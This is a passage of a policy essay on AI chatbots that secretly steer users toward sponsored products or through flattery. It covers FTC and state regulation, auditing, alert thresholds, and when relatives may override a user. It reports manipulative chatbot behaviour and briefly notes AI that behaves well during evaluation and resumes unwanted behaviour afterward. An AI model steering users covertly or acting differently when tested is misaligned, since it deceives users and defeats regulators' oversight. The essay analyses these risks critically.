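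In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement that would apply this law to hidden steering. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies present their products as accurate and objective, so consumers expect them to aim for accuracy. A company that secretly designs its AI to pursue another goal may be deceiving consumers. Errors caused by the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concern. A company can protect itself by disclosing the other goal clearly rather than in fine print.

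The FTC's main concern is ideology. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", and in the proposal the FTC criticises a Colorado law that makes AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. But the theory also covers other undisclosed objectives, which seem to include a secret sales target.

*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Washington research group FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

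Other comments were more critical. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the FTC stretches its definition of deception when it infers a promise of undistorted answers, but supports the distinction between deliberate steering and technical error. EFF (2026), a digital rights group commenting with two others, objects that every model reflects its developers' choices, so there is no "unaltered" version to compare it with. The groups also argue that compulsory disclaimers would violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares steering to a newspaper's editing and complains that the FTC did not identify any deceived consumers.

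These objections are much stronger against policing political slant than against policing hidden sales. An investigator can show that a shop earned a commission, told its chatbot to promote the product and disclosed neither, without needing a perfectly neutral model. The investigator can also compare the chatbot's answers with those the same model gives without the shop's instructions.

The FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from deliberate steering, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. Comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS reports that the FTC gave no date for a final version.

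So far, the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false claims about products. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a retreat from cases about what AI tools can do. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. A case about hidden steering would face both the FTC's reluctance and the difficulty of proof.

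### State laws on companion chatbots

Some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must do more for users they know are minors, such as reminding them to take breaks.

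As enacted, SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. They have to prove the violation and the injury, but not manipulation. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that this right lets users go to court without waiting for a regulator. New York's companion law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

SB 243 would cover little of the steering that researchers have studied. It doesn't directly prohibit a companion chatbot from making an adult feel guilty for logging off, and it exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service. A worried relative also can't sue just because they dislike what the chatbot says.

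Mills lists several recent actions against companion platforms, including settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a complaint to the FTC and a €5 million Italian fine against the developer of the chatbot Replika. These actions show that the companies face legal risk, but they provide little evidence about manipulation. A settlement doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and Italy fined Replika's developer for breaching data protection rules.

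### Giving outsiders the evidence

Most of these laws are hard to use without the company's records. Several proposals would change that, though nobody seems to have tested any of them on AI advice.

Operators could list in a public register who pays them and what they have told their chatbots to promote. In the e-book shop, a warning and labels barely changed what people chose, but journalists and consumer groups could use a register to decide which chatbots to examine. Some operators might also drop a commission they would be embarrassed to publish. Critics can object that a chatbot's full instructions contain trade secrets and may help people get round its safeguards. Publishing only the payments and the products would mostly avoid these problems. The register would miss steering that comes from training, and a dishonest operator could lie in it.

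A law could also require companies to keep dated copies of their chatbots' instructions and commission contracts for several years, since bad financial advice may take that long to do visible damage. These documents contain little personal information. Storing everyone's conversations would create a large privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and affairs, so the law could let users decide whether to keep their own. An investigator could then match a saved chat to the instructions in force that day.

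An outside auditor could use those records to run the comparison described earlier, with and without the instructions. The auditor would not have to define perfect advice, just count how often each version recommended the sponsored product. But an auditor the company pays has a conflict of interest too, and an operator can change its instructions the day after an inspection. Testing archived instructions from randomly chosen dates would make it harder to evade the audit that way.

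Regulators can collect some evidence without the company's help by posing as customers. European consumer authorities already have the power to make test purchases under a false identity. Suppose an honest shopping assistant would recommend a sponsored product first in 20% of conversations, and one with secret instructions would do so in 60%. A customer who has only one conversation could not tell which kind of assistant they were using, but a regulator could hold 30 conversations and open an investigation if a sponsored product came first in at least 12. The honest assistant would reach 12 about 1% of the time, and the one with secret instructions would reach it about 99% of the time.

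The regulator would still have to know which products were sponsored. It would also need to know how often an honest assistant would recommend them, because companies may sponsor their best products. A test customer can't easily imitate someone who has confided in an AI companion for three months. And the system may detect the test. The European Commission's guidelines describe an AI that behaves well during an evaluation and resumes the unwanted behaviour afterwards.

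A legal duty of loyalty would go further by requiring the company to put the user's interests before its own. Lawyers already owe their clients such a duty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed something similar for companies that hold personal data, because people depend on these companies and can't check what they do. Chatbot users are in much the same position. The idea has some indirect support from Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, where sellers treated buyers much better when the sellers were liable for the result.

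Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised Balkin's proposal, partly because a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. For AI advice, a duty to users could also be too vague to enforce. Two honest advisers may disagree about whether a man should keep his pension, and a company afraid of lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing pensions at all. People who can't afford a human adviser would then lose useful help.

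A narrower rule would forbid operators to take payments that depend on what the user chooses. Britain has banned such commissions for financial advisers recommending new retail investments since the end of 2012. An investigator could check compliance from contracts and bank records, without reading anyone's conversations. But commissions also pay for services that are free to the user, so some operators would have to start charging or close. The rule also wouldn't address sycophancy, because the operator of a chatbot that flatters users may earn nothing from any particular choice they make.

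## How sure should a third party be before overriding the user?

Third parties who suspect that an AI is steering someone are rarely certain. How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do, because an unnecessary phone call does much less harm than an unnecessary freeze on someone's bank account.

### How often an alert is right

As a made-up example, suppose a monitor checks 10,000 conversations, 1% of which are manipulative. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 manipulative conversations (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones (5%). Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are correct.

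If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

The same monitor does much better where manipulation is more common.

| Base rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 conversations | False alerts per 10,000 conversations | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
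| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Nobody knows the base rate of hidden steering. The nearest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. These figures include flattery and honest mistakes, and they measure the potential for distortion, not whether it happened, so they are only a rough guide to manipulation.

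With the invented error rates, about 1% of a monitor's alerts would be right at a base rate of 0.076%, and 61% would be right at a base rate of 8%. Watching conversations about relationships more closely than others would therefore make sense, but they are also among the conversations people most want to keep private.

False alerts also accumulate. With a 5% false-alarm rate, someone who has 20 honest conversations in a week would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alert, if the monitor's mistakes were independent. Some of the detectors that Srivastav and colleagues tested had rates well above 5%.

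### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that the user is heading for harm, *C* the cost of interfering wrongly and *B* the expected benefit of interfering rightly. On average, interfering gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose the user could lose 100 units, another invented number. A phone call does 1 unit of harm if the worry is mistaken, and prevents the loss 30% of the time if it isn't, so *B* is 30. For an account freeze, the same harm is 20 units and the success rate is 80%, so *B* is 80.

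| Response | Cost if wrong | Expected benefit if right | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 1 | 30 | 1/31, or about 3% |
| Account freeze | 20 | 80 | 20/100, or 20% |

If an alert's 15% chance of being right is also the chance of harm, the alert justifies the call but not the freeze. The table assumes that a freeze has no downside for the user when the worry is correct. If the downside is 20 units in that case too, *B* falls to 60 and the probability needed to justify a freeze becomes 25%.

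Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be nearly certain that the patient has cancer before using it.

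The rule compares an action only with doing nothing. With these numbers, a freeze does more good than a phone call only if the probability of harm is above about 28%. Between 20% and 28%, a freeze is better than doing nothing, but a call is better still.

It may be better to find out more before doing either. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes three options doctors usually have: rule the disease out, investigate further, or treat without more tests. Suppose a daughter receives an alert with a 15% chance of being right, then does her own check, which has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the monitor. If her check also finds a problem, the probability rises to 77%, enough for a freeze. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%, too low even for the call. This works only if her check is independent of the monitor, so she would learn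 more by asking the pension scheme for its figures than by running the same transcript through a similar detector.

### What the calculation leaves out

The probability of harm differs from the probability of manipulation. Roughly half of the chatbots in the index-fund experiment secretly promoted the better fund. If only half of manipulative conversations lead toward harm, a 15% chance of manipulation means about an 8% chance of harm from it, which would still justify the call. An honest chatbot can also give harmful advice, which a manipulation detector may miss.

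The rule also leaves out the harm of monitoring people who never set off an alert. In the example, calling every flagged user would do 2,700 units of good (90 × 30) and 495 units of harm, a net gain of about 0.22 units for each of the 10,000 conversations. If the loss of privacy harms users by more than that per conversation, on average, the monitoring does more harm than good overall.

How much a person stands to lose is partly a personal judgement. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists five things that make a risk reasonable or unreasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much that goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. An outsider can investigate most of these but will find it hard to judge how much the goal matters to the person. For example, a daughter can calculate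 when her father's savings would run out, but not how much leaving money to his grandchildren matters to him.

### Whether anyone may override a competent adult

John Stuart Mill would have said that no probability of harm to the user, however high, is enough to justify overriding them. In *On Liberty* (1859), excerpted in the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *John Stuart Mill*, he argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason with him, persuade him or plead with him. On this view, a daughter may try as hard as she likes to talk her father out of a pension transfer, but she may not block it, even if she is certain he will regret it.

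Mill made an exception for ignorance. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought that others should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Soft paternalism develops this exception. It allows interference when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism sometimes allows interference even with an informed, voluntary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives several arguments for going further than Mill. Interference may do more good than harm, or may limit a person's freedom now to protect it later. For example, a man who gives away everything he owns will have far fewer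 choices next year. People might also agree in advance to some interference because they know their own weaknesses. This last argument is stronger for a trusted contact, since the user really has agreed.

The main argument against hard paternalism is that people have a right to make bad decisions. If an outsider can overrule any choice that looks foolish, people are free to make only the choices the outsider approves of. *Supported Decision Making in South America* lists the results of earlier decisions among the reasons societies have restricted the legal rights of people with disabilities. By that standard, somebody with a disability could lose control of the rest of their money after one bad investment, although people without disabilities often make bad investments too.

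Soft paternalism seems the better guide for third parties who suspect that an AI has misled a user, because it lets them act on that problem without judging how the user should live. Before overriding the user, a third party would need good reason to think that the choice is uninformed or not voluntary, and the probability of harm would also have to be above the threshold.

### Is a manipulated choice voluntary?

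Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Misinformation, compulsion, excitement and clouded judgement all reduce it. He illustrates this with a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor says will harm him:

- If the patient wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, he isn't choosing the harm, and the state may protect him from his ignorance.
- If he wants the harm for its own sake, the state may presume that something is wrong until he convinces an impartial panel otherwise.
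- If he understands the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, the state should normally let him decide, unless the risk is extreme.

A father who believes a chatbot's 7% forecast is guaranteed resembles the first patient. Once he understands that it isn't guaranteed and still prefers the chance of leaving something to his grandchildren, he is much more like the third.

Deception is therefore an easier case than manipulation without false statements, which philosophers disagree about. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. The entry also describes Sarah Buss's objection that a manipulator usually relies on the target to make a choice, so doesn't take the choice away. A possible reply is that people have less control over their lives when false beliefs or pressure stop them from reaching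 their own goals. This reply is convincing for the index-fund savers, who presumably wanted more money but chose the fund that would give them less. It is less convincing when a chatbot's warmth has changed what someone wants.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that gentle influence from an AI can look like consent, because the user notices no pressure and feels the decision is their own. If so, a user's apparent agreement isn't evidence that they chose freely. *Who's in Charge?* offers some support for this, finding that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. Some users who sent personal messages drafted by the AI later regretted them and felt that the words weren't theirs.

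But a third party could use this argument to dismiss anything the user says. If "I've thought about it and I still want to" counts for nothing, the user has no way to show that the decision is their own. Feinberg avoids this by letting the person rebut the presumption with evidence that the choice is really theirs, even if it is unwise.

Showing that a chatbot manipulated someone also doesn't show that the manipulation caused their choice. In the index-fund experiment, about 36% of savers chose the worse fund without advice, compared with about 66% when a chatbot promoted it. Unless the chatbot also put some people off the worse fund, more than half of the manipulated savers who chose it would have done so anyway.

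A practical test is to give the user the missing information, remove the pressure for a while and ask again. If the father has seen what he would give up and has had time to think without the chatbot, his second answer is good evidence of what he wants.

### When the AI is right and the relative is wrong

Relatives also sometimes suspect good advice. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a relative does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 73% of the time. These numbers are also invented, and they apply only if nobody has told the AI to favour an answer.

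Savers whose chatbot promoted the better index fund chose it much more often than savers without advice, which suggests that overriding good AI advice would do damage. If relatives judge funds no better than the unadvised savers did, a relative who insisted on choosing would often replace the better fund with the worse one. The relative may also object for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice, such as disliking AI or feeling left out of the decision.

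Relatives are more likely to be right about facts the user never told the chatbot, such as a history of gambling or a promise to a sister, so they should say which fact or figure they think the AI got wrong. Saying "I don't trust that thing" gives the user nothing to check and would apply equally to life-saving advice.

### Third parties with something to gain

Relatives can have worse motives than a dislike of AI. AARP (2023) estimates that financial exploitation costs Americans over 60 about $28.3 billion a year, and that people the victim knows cause nearly three quarters of the losses. It also estimates that 87.5% of victims exploited by somebody they know never report it to the authorities, compared with about a third of those exploited by strangers. An alert about an older person's money could therefore go to the person who is taking it, though most relatives presumably don't steal,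 and these figures don't measure how many do.

A controlling partner could also misuse an alert. A man who says a chatbot has turned his wife against him may be right, since *Who's in Charge?* describes AI systems that firmly labelled people "toxic" or "abusive" after hearing one side. Or he may be abusive and want to cut her off from a source of support. His complaint would be the same in either case, so a third party should speak to the wife alone before restricting anything.

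Institutions can get the threshold wrong because they don't bear all the losses. In the earlier example, the customer lost 20 units from a wrongful freeze. If the bank loses only 1 unit of goodwill from that freeze but must refund every fraud it misses, it will want to freeze accounts once the probability of fraud reaches about 1%. If it faces lawsuits over frozen accounts and pays nothing for missed fraud, it may do nothing even when it is nearly sure of fraud. An AI company could send too many alerts to protect itself from blame, leaving relatives to sort out which ones matter.

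A well-meaning third party can also become a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. This may be acceptable on balance, but helping her honestly would have been better. A daughter who secretly adds an instruction to her father's chatbot to discourage the pension transfer would be giving it a hidden goal. If he found out, he would have good reason to distrust both her and the chatbot.

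### What guardianship shows

Guardianship, in which a court gives one person control over some or all of another's decisions, is the most extreme way to override someone. The evidence about it comes from older people and people with disabilities, not AI users, but it shows what can happen when a protector has too much power.

GAO (2016), the US Congress's audit office, found that the extent of abuse by guardians was unknown because states lacked basic data. Financial exploitation appeared to be among the most common kinds. GAO's *Incapacitated Adults* describes an earlier review that identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation between 1990 and 2010. In 20 cases GAO examined, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. GAO investigators using fictitious identities also passed the screening for guardians, although one identity had bad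 credit and another had a dead person's Social Security number.

Disclosure and a judge's approval don't necessarily prevent conflicts of interest. CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company* (2026) reports on a California professional whom a court often appointed to manage older people's affairs. She hired a home-care company her husband had founded, and often disclosed the connection. A judge approved the payments, although court rules generally prohibit such conflicts. She says she fully complied with the law.

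Guardianship is also hard to undo. In November 2025, police in Nebraska arrested a guardian who faced charges including abuse of a vulnerable adult. More than a month later, she still had authority over at least 25 people, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Woman charged with theft remained the court-appointed guardian for dozens*. Nearly five months after the arrest, she was still guardian of six. Flatwater Free Press' *No capacity* reports that the state's public guardian, meant as a last resort, initially turned down 98% of appointments in a year, usually because it had no room. One lawyer needed three months to find a client a new guardian.

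### Supporting a decision instead of taking it over

In supported decision-making, people with disabilities choose others to help them understand, make and carry out decisions, but keep the final say. The UN committee that oversees the convention on disability rights wants countries to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. According to *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons*, the committee says support must be voluntary, fit the person's needs, respect their wishes and include safeguards against abuse. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* reports that nearly 40 American states recognise supported decision-making in law.

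This suits many AI users. A supporter could read a conversation with the father, explain the pension documents and go with him to see an adviser. Supporters can also steer people, so others need a way to challenge them. *Measurable Indicators of CRPD for People with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* calls for mechanisms that let third parties challenge a supporter they believe is acting against the person's wishes.

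But people can refuse voluntary support. The Singaporean mother who thought she was helping Elon Musk would probably have refused it, because she didn't believe she needed help. Supported decision-making is therefore a good first choice, but it can't replace every restriction for people whose illness or false beliefs lead them to reject help while they lose their home.

### An order of responses

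These considerations suggest starting with steps that are easy to reverse. The order below combines the threshold rule with the evidence on misuse, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Response | How easily people can reverse it | Safeguards it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the user about the decision and offer information | Very easily, since the user can ignore it | Disclose any personal interest, ask before reading the conversation and accept a refusal |
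| 2. Suggest an independent check or a voluntary delay | The user can cancel it at any time | Let the user choose the adviser, set an end date and check for real deadlines |
| 3. Alert a contact whom the user named in advance | The contact can't unlearn what the alert reveals | Share as little as possible, tell the user, and let them exclude people and subjects |
| 4. Hold one transaction without the user's agreement | The payment can go ahead later, but an opportunity may pass | Record specific evidence, set a short time limit, and have someone with nothing to gain review the hold |
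| 5. Restrict the user's accounts for weeks or months | Only partly, because missed opportunities and damaged trust may remain | Require legal authority, provide money for living costs, allow an independent appeal and end the restriction automatically |
| 6. Ask a court to appoint a guardian | Slowly and with difficulty | Require proof of incapacity and of failed milder steps, limit the guardian's powers, ban payments to the guardian's family and review the need regularly |

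Some systems already include a few of these safeguards. ChatGPT's alerts don't include a transcript, and Singapore's restriction orders provide money for daily expenses, although the police decide the appeals. Financial Advisor's *Senators, GAO Decry Elder Financial Abuse by Guardians* reports that the GAO has urged courts to confirm that each guardianship is necessary, consider milder alternatives first and periodically check whether the need remains.

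Third parties needn't try every step in turn. If a customer is about to make a transfer that nobody can recover, a bank may have to hold it first and talk afterwards, like the bystander at the bridge. A shorter hold requires less certainty. An hour's hold that does 2 units of harm and works 40% of the time is justified at a probability of only about 5%, so the 15% alert would be enough. The bank would need new evidence to extend the hold.

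If the user then gets the missing facts, has time to think and still wants to go ahead, soft paternalism gives the third party no further reason to stop them. The daughter can tell her father that she disagrees and ask him to call her if anything changes, but he decides what to do with his pension.
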